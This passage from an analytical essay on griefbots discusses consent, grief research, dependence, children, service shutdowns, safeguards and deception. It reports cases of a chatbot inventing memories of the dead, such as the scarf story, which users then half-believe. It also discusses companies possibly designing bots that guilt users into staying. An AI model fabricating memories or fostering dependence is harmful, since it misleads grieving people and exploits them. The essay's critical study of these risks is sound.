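A careful donor can reduce this problem by allowing only scripted lines that her executor has approved, or by giving a named person the power to end the project. In Jones's case, it also helped that he had lent his voice to a fictional villain. Listeners who heard the slur had no reason to think that he held such a view, whereas a griefbot of Jones himself would have presented that view as his own.

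Jones's consent didn't settle the complaint from SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which supports the right of its members and their estates to control digital replicas. Other performers had been imitating Vader in video games, and the union filed an unfair labor practice charge because Epic's subsidiary had replaced such work with AI without bargaining. Jones could not consent to that on the other performers' behalf. The union reportedly dropped the charge in July 2025, after members ratified a new video-game agreement, though neither side had announced the withdrawal (Gaming Amigos, *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice*, 2025).

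### Joaquin Oliver and gun control

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him and sixteen other people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. His parents, Manuel and Patricia, became campaigners. On the sixth anniversary of the shooting, they launched a project to play re-created voices of people killed by guns in phone calls to members of Congress, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gun victims’ AI-generated voices are used in messages sent to lawmakers* (2024) describes. In August 2025, on what would have been Joaquin's twenty-fifth birthday, the former CNN correspondent Jim Acosta interviewed an AI avatar of him.

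A New York company produced the avatar, and Manuel told The Daily Beast that he had supplied Joaquin's writings, including some fictional stories. In five minutes, the avatar talked about basketball, Star Wars and gun violence. According to Semafor, it recommended "stronger gun control laws, mental health support, and community engagement". Manuel called it "a very legit Joaquin" in the conversation The Daily Dot reports. He also said he knew he wasn't bringing his son back, and that hearing the voice was worth any criticism. Many people did criticize the avatar, and TheWrap quoted one phrase, "grotesque puppet show", in its headline.

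Unlike Jones, Joaquin had not given consent. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression?* (2025) points out that the technology didn't exist when he died, so he could not have expected or consented to this. The article makes the same point about a 2024 video in India, in which a simulation of the daughter of the Tamil Tigers' founder urged Tamils to fight for freedom more than a decade after her death.

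Joaquin's parents have a serious case for making this decision on his behalf. They knew him better than any critic did, were responsible for him when he died, and concealed nothing about how they made the avatar. Surely nobody has a stronger right to decide for a murdered teenager. Someone shot dead at school would also probably have wanted fewer shootings.

But proxy consent works best when the proxy is deciding about the other person's affairs, and here the parents were also advancing a cause of their own. If another bereaved family had a simulation of their daughter argue for arming teachers, anyone who admired the Olivers' interview but hated that one would have to ask whether they objected to the simulation or to the policy. Joaquin's writings may show that he favoured stricter gun laws, but his parents could have read those writings aloud. The avatar added new testimony in his name,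 and they had no evidence that he agreed to that.

### Relatives who disagree or profit

The Olivers at least agreed with each other, and they had their son's papers. But having someone's papers doesn't settle much about consent. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* observes that people who leave data behind may never have intended it for a new interactive form. A woman who texts her brother about her divorce expects him to read the message, and perhaps to keep it. The message also contains information about her former husband, who is alive and may not want a chatbot discussing him. She couldn't have consented on his behalf.

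Strangers can create a simulation without access to private papers. In March 2024, a video on Chinese platforms showed the dead entertainer Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. Shi and DiFranzo report that his father asked for the video's removal and said nobody had consulted the family. They connect the video to a wider trade in such re-creations, which includes paid training courses.

Family members can also have interests of their own. For Kim Kardashian's birthday in 2020, her husband, the rapper Kanye West, gave her a hologram of her late father. It told her that she had married "the most, most, most, most, most genius man in the whole world." According to Index on Censorship, West probably influenced the script. An heir who licenses a dead person's voice for money has a similar conflict of interest, because the heir decides whether that person would have agreed and is paid only if the answer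 is yes.

If every relative had a veto, one estranged cousin could delete a widow's memorial, but if the account holder decided everything, that cousin could not stop the bot from telling stories about him. Shi and DiFranzo propose instead that affected people have standing to object. The provider would have to preserve the disputed material, say who authorised it, review the complaint and explain the result. It might then remove one shared photograph, or pause the voice, and leave the rest. At present, objectors often have no dedicated way to complain. Of the 93 products, 18 had no visible route for complaints, and another 52 had only a generic way to report content.

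### When the dead left no instructions

Most people die without saying anything about being simulated, so the default rule matters a great deal. One possible rule prohibits simulation unless the person agreed to it, and another permits it unless they refused. A third requires someone to work out from the person's known values what they would have said.

In *Digital Cloning of the Dead*, Iwasaki (2024) ran a US survey experiment on how a dead person's decision affects whether people accept a digital simulation of them. The simulation was socially acceptable to 58% of respondents when they were told that the person had consented, compared with 3% when the person had refused. Most respondents (59%) opposed their own digital resurrection. Iwasaki therefore leans towards prohibiting simulations without consent, although he says only that prohibition "might be one way to protect their rights" in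 De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent*. *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025) similarly proposes a "digital right to be dead".

A majority of 59% is a fairly weak basis for a default, since the other 41% either disagree or have unclear wishes. A better argument is that wrongly permitting a simulation is worse than wrongly prohibiting one. If a simulation is wrongly prohibited, survivors lose a comfort or a curiosity but keep the letters and recordings, whereas wrongly permitting one lets a machine speak in the name of somebody who would have hated it.

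Defenders of an opt-out rule can reply that hardly anyone fills in forms about their death, so prohibition would also deny families something that many of the dead would gladly have given. The obvious precedent is organ donation. Since 2020, English law has treated most adults as willing donors unless they opted out, though staff still consult the family. But a transplant can save a life, and people know roughly what a surgeon will do with a kidney. A simulation offers a smaller and less certain benefit, and it goes on producing words in the dead person's name. The precedent also assumes that people had a chance to refuse. Someone who died in 2005 had no such chance, so we can't infer anything about her wishes from her silence, though we may infer a little from the silence of someone who dies in 2035.

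Inferring consent from a person's values avoids treating everyone alike. A man who spent his retirement recording stories for his grandchildren has left some evidence of what he would want, and so has a woman who burned her diaries. Relatives already make this sort of judgement for unconscious patients, though they don't always judge correctly. The inference is riskier with simulations because a dead person's opinions are much easier to establish than their willingness to be simulated. A campaigner's record may show support for an environmental group's cause, for example, without showing willingness to appear in its video.

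Literary executors have sometimes published work against the writer's explicit wishes. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, and Brod published *The Trial* instead. Gabriel García Márquez decided that his last novel should be destroyed, and his sons published it in 2024. Plenty of readers are grateful to Brod, which suggests that a work's value to the living can sometimes outweigh its author's wishes. That argument doesn't transfer easily to a Kafka chatbot, because refusing to build one destroys none of his writing, while burning *The Trial* would have destroyed something irreplaceable.

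### Wishes and uses

A single default for every purpose is probably a mistake. Participants in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* judged griefbots by their purpose and timing and by the user's state. Few people would apply the same rules to a widower's evening conversation and an election advertisement. The table sets the donor's wishes against four kinds of use and gives what seems to be the strongest argument wherever people could reasonably disagree.

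| Donor's wishes | Private | Public | Commercial | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Little dispute, if the user agrees too | For: she chose to address strangers | Against: nobody can ask her again when the product changes | Against: supporting a cause isn't approving every sentence |
| No | For: it may comfort a widower, and nobody else need hear it | For: later generations may lose a witness to history | Little dispute: respect the refusal | Little dispute: respect the refusal |
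| Unknown | For: the comfort is real, and her objection is a guess | Against: strangers can't tell her views from the model's | Against: her silence shouldn't become someone's income | Against: she can't disown the message |
| Long dead | Little dispute | For: it may interest people who would never read his letters | Against: no relative is left to restrain the seller | Against: he knew nothing of the dispute |

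Disney has sixteen hours of Robin Williams's unreleased recordings as the Genie in *Aladdin*, and his will bars their use until 2039, according to Qué!'s *Disney tiene 16 horas de voz inédita de Robin Williams* (2026). The end of that ban won't amount to permission. Unless he also said what should happen afterwards, his wishes about commercial use will then move from the second row of the table to the third.

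A private simulation of someone who refused is harder to judge. A widower may badly need the conversation, and his wife may have told him plainly that she didn't want it. A specialist company could turn him away if it knew. But he could still describe her from memory to an ordinary chatbot without anyone finding out, so in practice her refusal would hold only if he were willing to keep a promise.

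## Do griefbots help or harm the people who use them?

A widower might avoid a simulation of his wife because he promised her he would, or because using it is bad for him. Many people assume it must be bad for him, since he ought to be getting used to her absence. Others think talking to it could do him as much good as visiting her grave. Both opinions draw on ideas about grief that are older than chatbots.

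### Two ideas of grief

For much of the twentieth century, therapists influenced by Freud thought that mourners recovered by detaching themselves from the dead. In the 1990s Dennis Klass and his colleagues argued that many healthy mourners instead keep up a relationship with the person who died, and that this relationship, which they called a continuing bond, can help them cope. *The digital afterlife* (Moriuchi, Hollebeek and colleagues, 2026) describes some common ways to do this, such as keeping the person's possessions, posting messages on an online memorial, or imagining what the person would have said about a problem.

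The other idea is adaptation, in which mourners gradually learn to live without the person who died. The psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor told National Geographic that in ordinary grief "there's less yearning and more acceptance as time goes on." That change doesn't happen in prolonged grief disorder, which clinicians diagnose when symptoms last more than a year. According to the psychiatric review *Prolonged Grief Disorder*, about 7–10% of bereaved people have intense grief that stays intense. Another 16–20% begin with intense grief that declines over time, often without treatment.

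The two ideas are compatible, since a widow can talk to her husband's photograph every evening and know that he isn't coming home. Their implications for a griefbot, which replies, are less clear. If continuing bonds help people, a griefbot is another way to maintain them, and it should be especially useful to someone who never got to say goodbye. If recovery depends on adaptation, the effect depends on whether the replies make the death easier or harder to accept. Part of grieving is expecting to hear from someone and not hearing from them. A griefbot spares the mourner some of those disappointments, but they may be how people learn that the death is permanent. In *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’*, Lindemann (2022) similarly describes grief as a long process in which people can be torn between acknowledging and denying a loss, and argues that a bot able to shape their feelings may disturb that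 process.

In *Non-death loss and GenAI*, Manevich and Haber (2026) offer a way to combine the two ideas. They describe mourning as turning an external relationship into an internal one, and suggest that a griefbot might serve as a "transitional object", the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott's term for things like the blanket a small child clings to when its mother is away. Children usually outgrow the blanket. But as Manevich and Haber recognise, a blanket doesn't talk, so we can't tell from the comparison whether adults would outgrow a griefbot.

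### A single session with sixteen mourners

The study by Manning and colleagues is one of the few in which researchers watched bereaved people use a griefbot. Sixteen adults aged 22 to 50 each described someone they had lost, then exchanged messages over Zoom with two simulations of that person, one in first-person mode and one in third-person mode. Each conversation lasted about 20 minutes, and the researchers randomised the order. One researcher, the operator, copied each message into ChatGPT, checked GPT-4's reply, edited it lightly if necessary and pasted it into the chat. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds. Another researcher stayed on camera throughout and interviewed the participant afterwards.

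Participants generally preferred first-person mode because it felt like talking to the person who had died. "It just feels like I'm getting the closure I needed so bad," one woman said. Another woman, whose grandmother had promised to visit her after death, thanked the bot for keeping the promise and asked it to come again.

Third-person mode gave people more distance, which some found steadying and others awkward. One man was uncomfortable when the bot introduced itself, like a stranger, as his grandfather's representative. A woman who had lost her mother preferred third-person mode because the first-person version was "almost too real". Another participant found it more like her grandmother, who used to deliver monologues as the narrator did.

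Participants cared much more about whether replies sounded right than whether they were accurate. One man lost interest in his simulated stepfather after it used a greeting the real one never would have, although the biographical details were correct. Another participant complained that the messages were long and dry, like emails. A third was so impressed by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" that they wondered how the bot had thought of it, though the question, while touching, would suit almost anybody.

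Many participants also worried that they would come to rely on the bot if they kept using it. One man imagined months of use and said, "I don't know if I would like the person I would become." But they worried mostly about other people. A woman who had found her own conversation meaningful feared for her brother, who was still asking months later how the person who died could have done this to him. She thought he might get addicted to looking for an answer.

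The participants' reactions to their one conversation were positive, as Marketplace reported. But Manning and colleagues didn't measure grief before or after it and had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether it helped anyone to grieve. All the participants were willing to talk to a simulation. The researchers had asked about their emotional readiness, and a human checked every reply. Only two participants had lost the person within the past year, and three had lost them at least twenty years ago.

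The sample is also too small to rule out serious harm to a minority. If 7–10% of bereaved people have prolonged grief, we would expect one or two of the sixteen participants to have it, and probably fewer among people who felt ready for the experiment. If griefbots seriously harmed one user in twenty, and the harm was visible immediately, a study of sixteen people would still have a 44% chance of including nobody who was harmed.

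### Evidence from longer use

In an earlier study, *The "Conversation" about Loss*, Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners, nine of them men, who had chosen to use chatbots. Five had used a chatbot at least partly to simulate the person who died, and the others had mostly used Replika, a companion app, as a friend or partner.

The interviewees were overwhelmingly positive. One man, who had never been close to his father, found it "strangely therapeutic" to have a conversation the two had never managed. His simulated father offered to pray for him, as the real one would have. A woman used her bot late at night, when she was alone and didn't want to tire her friends by repeating herself, though she said talking to friends and family was more effective. A third interviewee, whose fiancée had died eight years earlier, used the bot "to refresh my memory, so that I could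 connect with the memory." This use is close to the internal relationship Manevich and Haber describe.

These three had each talked to their simulations for a total of three to eleven hours, which hardly amounts to dependence. But Xygkou and colleagues recruited through social media and forums, including forums for chatbot users. Someone who tried a griefbot once and hated it would have been less likely to see the advertisement. Li and Lan interviewed only people who had kept using a griefbot for at least a month, so their sample is probably skewed in the same way. One participant in their study called her AI grandmother a crutch, and many were wary of relying too much on their griefbots.

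Defenders sometimes claim that griefbots make people more sociable. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Transforming the Grieving Process*, the interviewer says research seems to support this, and her guest, Berreby, thinks the reason is that society doesn't like grief. That explanation is plausible, since mourners who can talk freely to a bot may find it easier to be ordinary company for their friends. But the most striking example in Xygkou and colleagues' interviews is a widower whose Replika played a girlfriend rather than his late wife. He started visiting his parents for coffee and going to restaurants again. His story suggests that having something to talk to can help, but it gives no reason to make a bot imitate the dead.

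The most worrying finding comes from a 2023 study by Kawashima and colleagues, which Manevich and Haber summarise. Bereaved people who wanted to maintain a digital bond with the dead tended to have worse symptoms of prolonged grief about five months later. The study looked at what people wanted, so it doesn't show that using a griefbot made anyone worse. People whose grief is most severe may have the strongest wish to have someone back. The finding still suggests that a griefbot company's keenest customers may be the people most at risk.

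Most of the recent surveys ask whether people would use a griefbot. *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age’* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports that most Canadians in one survey would not use one after losing a partner. Moriuchi and colleagues showed videos about the technology to two groups of about 200 people and asked whether they intended to use it. Interest was greatest in roughly the first seven or eight years after a death, and liking the technology led to an intention to use it mainly among people who also thought it ethical. These results don't show how griefbots affect the people who use them.

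There seems to be no published trial of a griefbot. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (2026), a systematic review, included only 30 articles, on topics ranging from online memorials to virtual reality. Conventional treatment has been studied much more. epocrates' *Evidence supports psychotherapy for grief relief, but gaps remain* (2026) summarises a review of 169 randomised trials. The review found moderately strong evidence that individual psychotherapy helps bereaved adults.

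Researchers could run a similar trial of griefbots by randomly assigning volunteers to use a griefbot, write letters to the dead person, or do neither, and then measuring their grief for a year. Therapists already use such letters, and comparing the griefbot and letter groups would show whether getting a reply makes any difference. Measuring grief in an online program is feasible. *Living Memory Home for Dementia Care Pairs (LMH-4-DCP)* describes a pilot study of a website where about 100 mourners did structured writing and imagined dialogues. Their symptoms of prolonged grief fell significantly within a week. But intense grief often declines anyway, so without a comparison group this fall is weak evidence that the website helped. The same problem applies when griefbot users say they feel better.

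The interviews make it fairly likely that a few hours with a griefbot can comfort an adult who has chosen to use one. Critics worry mainly about people who talk to one every night in the first months after a death, and there is very little evidence about how that affects them.

### Dependence and profit

A griefbot is available at any hour, replies quickly and can discuss the same subject indefinitely. Manevich and Haber connect this with research that finds addiction-like features in prolonged grief. They suggest that repeated conversations with a simulation might reinforce the attachment that keeps a mourner stuck in grief, although they say nobody has established this.

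The 25 members of the public interviewed for *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* thought that the bot's ability to make the dead person seem present was the source of both the comfort and the danger. If they are right, a designer can't easily remove the danger and keep the comfort. Dependence is also hard to recognise from a usage log, because someone who talks to a griefbot every evening may be getting through a bad month or may have stopped seeing anyone else.

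The same paper cites the suicide of a 14-year-old American boy in February 2024 after conversations with a chatbot that played a fictional character. The case is a reason to worry about vulnerable people and companion chatbots generally, but it isn't evidence about simulations of the dead in particular.

Companies differ in how long they want people to use their griefbots. Undark (2024) reports that Seance AI meant its griefbot for short-term use, to give users a sense of closure. Practical Ethics' *On grief and griefbots* (2023) quotes the company You, Only Virtual, whose stated aim is that "we Never Have to Say Goodbye to those we love." To keep collecting monthly fees, a company could have its bot say that it misses its users or ask why they haven't visited, and such messages would be hard to ignore in a dead mother's voice.

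Therapists who charge by the session also earn more from patients who don't improve, but they have professional duties to their patients and can lose their licences. A griefbot company may have no comparable obligations. Griefbot companies have struggled to keep customers, which suggests that most users don't become dependent, but it also gives the remaining companies a stronger reason to make leaving difficult.

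### Children

Young children are still learning that death is permanent, so a simulation of a dead parent might confuse them in a way it wouldn't confuse an adult. The invented story of Sam, whose simulated mother began to describe meeting him in person, is disturbing for this reason. Manevich and Haber cite a 2025 study in which mental health professionals had serious reservations about giving AI tools to children who were expecting a parent to die.

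One real case is more encouraging. A father in Xygkou and colleagues' study had built a chatbot of his father, and on special days he let his daughter, who had never met her grandfather, talk to it. Afterwards she had questions that the simulation couldn't answer, and her father explained. The bot seems to have worked a bit like a family photograph album, with a parent there to talk about it. But the girl was not grieving for someone she had known and relied on, so we can learn little from her experience about how a griefbot would affect a child whose mother has just died.

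Companies have already considered children as an audience. *The Sound of Grief* (Pizzoli et al., 2024) describes a demonstration in which Amazon's Alexa read a story to a child in his grandmother's voice, and says the psychological effects of such experiences are still unclear. Even ordinary treatments have been little studied in bereaved children, who were involved in only 15 of the 169 trials in the review that epocrates summarises.

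### When the service ends

A griefbot can also disappear, and its user may then feel that the person has died again. When HereAfter closed in 2026, its customers could at least ask for their recordings. A generative griefbot is harder to preserve. The family can keep the messages and the prompt, but the same prompt may produce a noticeably different personality on another company's model.

The company can cause a similar loss without closing if it changes the model. One of Xygkou and colleagues' interviewees had confided in his Replika after his stepfather died. In its last months, it began to give strange replies and seemed angry with him, and he couldn't work out why. He found this frustrating even though his Replika was only playing a friend. If a simulated father behaved that way, his son might take it as his father's anger.

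Defenders might reply that mourners often lose things connected with the dead. They sell the house, or a phone company deletes the last voicemail, and most of them cope. An ending may even help someone who never got to say goodbye, which is why another of Xygkou and colleagues' interviewees was drawn to the idea of simulating a close friend. But he would have chosen when to say goodbye, whereas HereAfter's customers learned of the end from a company announcement. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) treats the ending of human–AI relationships in general as something to design for psychological safety.

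### Proposed safeguards

Session limits are the most obvious protection against dependence. Project December's credit system imposed one by accident, and rather harshly. A gentler limit might allow a certain number of minutes a day, or fewer conversations each month. But the woman who talked to her simulated father late at night said it helped her most at those times, and either limit, if strictly enforced, could cut off someone like her in the middle of a crisis.

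The retirement procedures Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want would let users end a griefbot deliberately, with some notice and perhaps a small ceremony. The two researchers also suggest retiring unused bots automatically, which would require a company to choose the waiting period carefully. Some families might want to talk to a grandfather's bot only on his birthday, and a six-month rule would delete it before the next one.

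Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's adults-only rule would be easy to get round. An age check at registration would stop a child from opening an account, but a parent could still hand over the phone. The father who supervised his daughter's conversations could do this, and so could a father who left his daughter alone with the bot.

Lindemann thinks that griefbots might support people with severe or prolonged grief, and that regulators might classify them as medical devices. This would direct griefbots towards the people other critics most want to protect, but it would also require evidence that they work. A less demanding form of clinical involvement would be for a therapist to ask how often a patient uses a griefbot and whether it is helping. Several of Xygkou and colleagues' interviewees thought that a chatbot should supplement human therapy, not replace it.

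Manevich and Haber have the most detailed list of rules. They want companies to monitor usage, refer users who show signs of trouble to a clinician, and plan for what happens if the service closes. They also consider it unethical to run a business that profits from prolonged emotional dependence. They wrote these rules for a hypothetical chatbot that would simulate a living person with dementia as they were before the illness, and they leave the question of how to apply them to later researchers.

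Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these safeguards protects griefbot users. The safeguards would also be much easier to impose on companies that sell griefbots than on general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao. A user who asks Doubao to speak as her dead mother hasn't signed up for a grief service, so she may not have a therapist, a plan for ending the simulation or the age check that a grief service would use.

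## Are users deceived, and when is that wrong?

A woman who asks Doubao to speak as her dead mother has typed the instruction herself, so she is unlikely to think that a person is writing the replies. She may still form other false beliefs. A simulation can cause at least four: that a human is speaking, that the dead person is speaking, that a statement comes from the dead person's record, and that an event the system describes really happened.

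People can hold any of these beliefs without the others. A granddaughter may know that her grandfather is dead and that a program wrote the reply, and still believe its story that he met Jean at a church hall. If he had texted her that story himself, she would be right that it came from him, but he might have embellished it.

A label at the start, such as "You are talking to an AI", corrects the belief that a human is speaking. It probably also discourages the belief that the dead person is speaking, at least in people who weren't already inclined to believe it. One interviewee in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* dismissed a simulated relative as "just a collection of data". Marketing can encourage the belief that the dead person is speaking. Campbell, Liu and Nyholm point out in *Can chatbots preserve our relationships with the dead* that Seance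 AI offers to let customers "make a connection with" someone who has died.

Some philosophers wouldn't call that belief simply false. Gan (2026), in *Digital survival with griefbots*, proposes that survival comes in degrees and depends partly on a person's own attitudes, so someone could survive to some extent in digital form. Even if he is right, a simulation made from forty text messages would presumably preserve very little of the person.

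Labeling the bot as an AI doesn't tell the user where any particular sentence came from. A more detailed label, such as "This AI learned from your grandmother's own messages," might be more misleading. Even if it is accurate, it can lead the user to assume that whatever the bot describes was in those messages.

### Make-believe

Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler, in *Communing with the Dead Online* (2022), defend chatbots as a way to continue a bond with the dead. They don't think users need to be fooled, because mourners knowingly take part in a fiction. Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), a standard work on the philosophy of fiction, helps explain how that could work. Walton describes children who agree that tree stumps are bears and run away from them without believing they are in danger. The stumps are props that determine what is true in the game, so a stump hidden in a thicket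 counts as a bear before anyone has found it. A griefbot would likewise be a prop in the mourner's fiction, though unlike a stump it can talk.

One man interviewed by Li and Lan decided that his simulated uncle's constant forgetting was normal at his uncle's age. A woman whose AI grandmother wrote that it could "only hug you in emptiness" apologised to it. She had felt guilty for once thinking that her grandmother, who was suffering, might be better off dead, and she seemed to receive forgiveness in the conversations. She does not seem to have been deceived, since she told the interviewers, "I know it is not real, but it made me feel so better."

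Other users worried that they would forget the bot wasn't the real person. One man who simulated a dead friend was afraid that he would come to treat the bot as his friend, then be hurt again when he discovered that it was only an AI. Users were most likely to step back from the fiction when the bot made a mistake, such as giving an illogical answer or contradicting what they remembered. These mistakes accidentally reminded users that they were talking to an AI, and better models will make fewer of them.

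In *Digital Replacement of the Dead*, Buben (2025) argues against Krueger and Osler that people might use a simulation to replace the person who died. There is some evidence on both sides. A man who showed his simulated grandfather new photos of his village told Li and Lan that it was as if his grandfather were still alive. But a woman described by Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos uploaded pictures and videos of her mother and found that the result had the right face and voice but none of her mother's "quirks and foibles and inner life". Replacement doesn't require a false belief, because someone can know exactly what a griefbot is and still prefer its company.

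A bigger problem for the make-believe defence is that mourners don't want all of it to be make-believe. The children never conclude that there are bears in the wood, but a reader of *I, Claudius* expects to learn something about Rome, and many griefbot users want to be reminded of a real person. They have to work out which parts of the fiction are also true, and people are bad at this. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio, in *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), gave students short stories containing factual errors and then tested their general knowledge. The students all knew the stories were fiction but still repeated errors from them, and a warning beforehand that the stories might contain errors made no difference. Make-believe therefore seems a good answer to the charge that griefbots trick people into thinking the dead are speaking, but a poor one to worries about invented memories.

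### Twenty-six users and a scarf

Li and Lan, at Fudan University in Shanghai, studied what happens to those memories. They recruited users through social media sites where people discuss digital mourning, and interviewed each one by audio call for 40 minutes to an hour. The users were 17 to 40 years old and had talked to their simulations for one month to two years.

The users did much to create the simulated person. When a bot didn't sound right, they often corrected it, as one woman did by typing, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." They also chose what to leave out. The same woman said she would gradually forget how stern and stubborn her father had been, because she didn't want him to become like that.

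Li and Lan describe memory changing in stages. At first the bot repeats what users have told it, which strengthens those memories. A 19-year-old said her memories of her grandmother had been vague when she tried to recall them alone, and chatting to the simulation had deepened them. Users then begin to idealise the dead person. Later, as they tell the bot about their current lives and show it photographs, it produces new material, and some users lose track of what is real.

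The main example of this last stage is Li and Lan's participant S17, the woman whose AI grandmother told her about the windy day and the scarf. She had been using Doubao for six months and had described her grandmother to it herself, so she knew better than anyone what information it had. But she couldn't tell from that whether she had forgotten the day.

This is fairly weak evidence that griefbots change people's memories. Li and Lan interviewed each participant only once, so they inferred the stages from users' recollections, and they had no independent record of what any grandmother did. Their interview guide includes a question about whether the AI had "subtly influenced" the user's actual memories, which might prompt people to find an influence. But interviews are also likely to miss the most serious cases. S17 could report the scarf only because she doubted it, whereas a user who had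 accepted it without thinking would now remember a windy day and have no reason to report it.

### Helena Ward on mnemonic distortion

In *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in November 2026, the philosopher Helena Ward calls this mnemonic distortion. It is an epistemic harm, meaning a harm to someone as a knower. According to the definition quoted by SmarterArticles, it occurs when "generated misrepresentations of the deceased become incorporated into our memory of the deceased". The user's idea of her mother then comes partly from the simulation.

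Ward traces the harm to boundary conflation, and compares it to reading a supposedly true account of a writer's life. If you already knew about the writer, you would recognise most of the book, so you would probably believe the rest and change your picture of the writer to fit. If someone had made up a few of the unfamiliar parts, you couldn't tell which ones from the book alone. Ward adds that people overestimate the accuracy of language models and tend to think a source that responds is more capable than one that doesn't, and that grief can impair thinking.

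Experiments on other kinds of chatbot support parts of this. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked them questions about it, five of which were misleading. People questioned by a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered a written survey. The false memories were still there a week later. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes a separate experiment by Pataranutaporn's group, in which people read an article and then either read a misleading summary of it or discussed it with a misleading chatbot. The chatbot produced more false memories than the summary.

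Researchers planted the falsehoods in those studies, but ordinary errors can have a similar effect. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports an experiment in which two consumer AI systems summarised short animations of a car hitting a pedestrian. Nineteen of the 20 summaries left out the collision. When people watched a clip and then read a summary that got a detail wrong, their memories shifted towards the summary.

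Remembering a clip from earlier in the day is different from remembering a grandmother. A closer comparison is an experiment that the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who also worked on the crime-video study, published with Jacqueline Pickrell in 1995. They told 24 adults a false story, supposedly from a relative, about getting lost in a shopping mall as a child. About a quarter of the adults came to remember it at least partly. S17 was in a similar position, except that the story seemed to come from the relative herself.

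Ward claims that simulations are distinctively risky because the user doesn't write the new material they produce and has no easy way to check it. An obvious objection is that memories of the dead are unreliable anyway. In Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?*, a memory scientist writes that she doesn't trust her memories of her own life and sees no reason to make an exception for people she has lost. Ward accepts that all memory is partly reconstruction, and that a sibling's version of events can alter what someone remembers. The listener doesn't write a sibling's stories either, but the sibling was often there, can say how sure they are, and may get things wrong in a direction the listener has learned to expect.

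A related objection is that mourners have always been selective. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* discusses the philosopher Michael Cholbi's observation that grieving people remember only the aspects of a person that suit their emotional needs. The woman who wanted to forget her father's sternness could have done so with a photograph album. Cholbi himself considers simulations superfluous and even harmful, because letters and videos already convey the person more vividly. But his observation does suggest that we shouldn't regard the bots as the cause of people's idealisation. Ward's account fits the scarf example much better.

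Some users reply that they want only a feeling of closeness. They have a point, since emotional fit may matter more than accuracy in making a simulation feel real, according to Hulick's *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (2026). Ward answers that a generative system supplies new content whatever the user wants from it. Someone who asks her simulated father about today's news will end up with a belief about what he would have thought, which a photograph of him couldn't give her.

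Even if the scarf story is a nice memory, and S17's grandmother may well have done something like it, a false memory seems bad for S17 mainly because she was trying to remember her grandmother. To the extent that the story is false, she is remembering something else. An invention can also make people less sure of their real memories. Anibal Astobiza argues in *When artificial memories make happiness uncertain* (Springer Nature Research Communities, 2026) that the mere prospect of artificial memories could weaken the confidence that gives genuine ones part of their value. S17 never believed the scarf story, so strictly speaking the bot didn't deceive her, but she now has less reason to trust the next thing she remembers.

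### People who never saw the label

S17 at least knew that an AI had written the story. If she had told her cousins about the scarf without mentioning the bot, they would have had no reason to doubt it.

Audiences can feel cheated even when very little is false, as with *Roadrunner* (2021), a documentary about the chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain, who killed himself in 2018. The director, Morgan Neville, told The New Yorker that he had used AI to create a few lines of narration in Bourdain's voice, including part of an email to a friend that asks whether the friend is happy. The film didn't identify these lines as AI-generated. Neville said that people close to Bourdain had approved, but Bourdain's estranged wife, Ottavia Busia, denied that she had.

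Bourdain had written those words, but viewers wrongly thought he had also said them aloud. That mistake matters, even though actors often read dead people's letters in documentaries, because people also judge from a voice how the speaker felt. Many viewers were watching for signs of what Bourdain was going through before he died, and software had produced the sadness they heard in that question.

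The video of Duwaraka, daughter of the Tamil Tigers' leader, involved a much larger deception because it presented her as alive. She reportedly died in 2009, at the end of Sri Lanka's civil war, and nobody found her body. In November 2023, a livestreamed event for Tamils in Britain introduced a middle-aged woman as Duwaraka, and she called on Tamils everywhere to continue the struggle. Muralikrishnan Chinnadurai, a fact-checker in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, told the BBC that he noticed glitches in the video and concluded that AI had generated the figure. Most viewers would not have looked so closely, and some had reason to hope that she was alive.

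Outsiders can be misled even when no one intends to deceive them. Pizzoli et al. mention AI-generated podcasts of made-up interviews with famous dead people. A listener who chooses one from a list has read its title, but someone who hears thirty seconds of it on social media has not. Pizzoli et al. also describe the funeral of an 87-year-old woman at which her image answered mourners' questions using clips she had recorded herself. StoryFile works the same way, and Robertson (2026), in *The Myths and Mess of Conversational Video AI*, finds that recorded answers can still feel live. A stranger who came across excerpts from the funeral and a podcast could easily mistake the genuine one for the fake.

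### What people can agree to

Deceiving someone usually means intending them to believe something false. The people behind the Duwaraka video probably intended this, and Neville at least chose not to tell his audience. Nobody intended S17 to believe in the scarf. ByteDance's responsibility is more like that of an antique dealer who mixes reproductions with originals. If the dealer puts up a sign that reads "Some items may be reproductions", the sign is honest and the customers have agreed to take a risk. They still have a legitimate complaint if the dealer could easily have tagged each item.

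Agreement makes a large difference. Audiences at a magic show have no complaint about being tricked, and neither does the woman who felt that her grandmother forgave her, because she knew she was talking to a simulation. Deception by a simulation seems wrong when the false belief matters to the person who holds it, that person hasn't accepted the risk, and whoever runs or shares the simulation could easily have prevented it. A user can accept the risk only for herself, not for her cousins, so people who pass on a simulation's words have a stronger duty to say where they came from than a company has to interrupt a customer who already knows she is using a simulation.

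### Reminders, marks and breaking character

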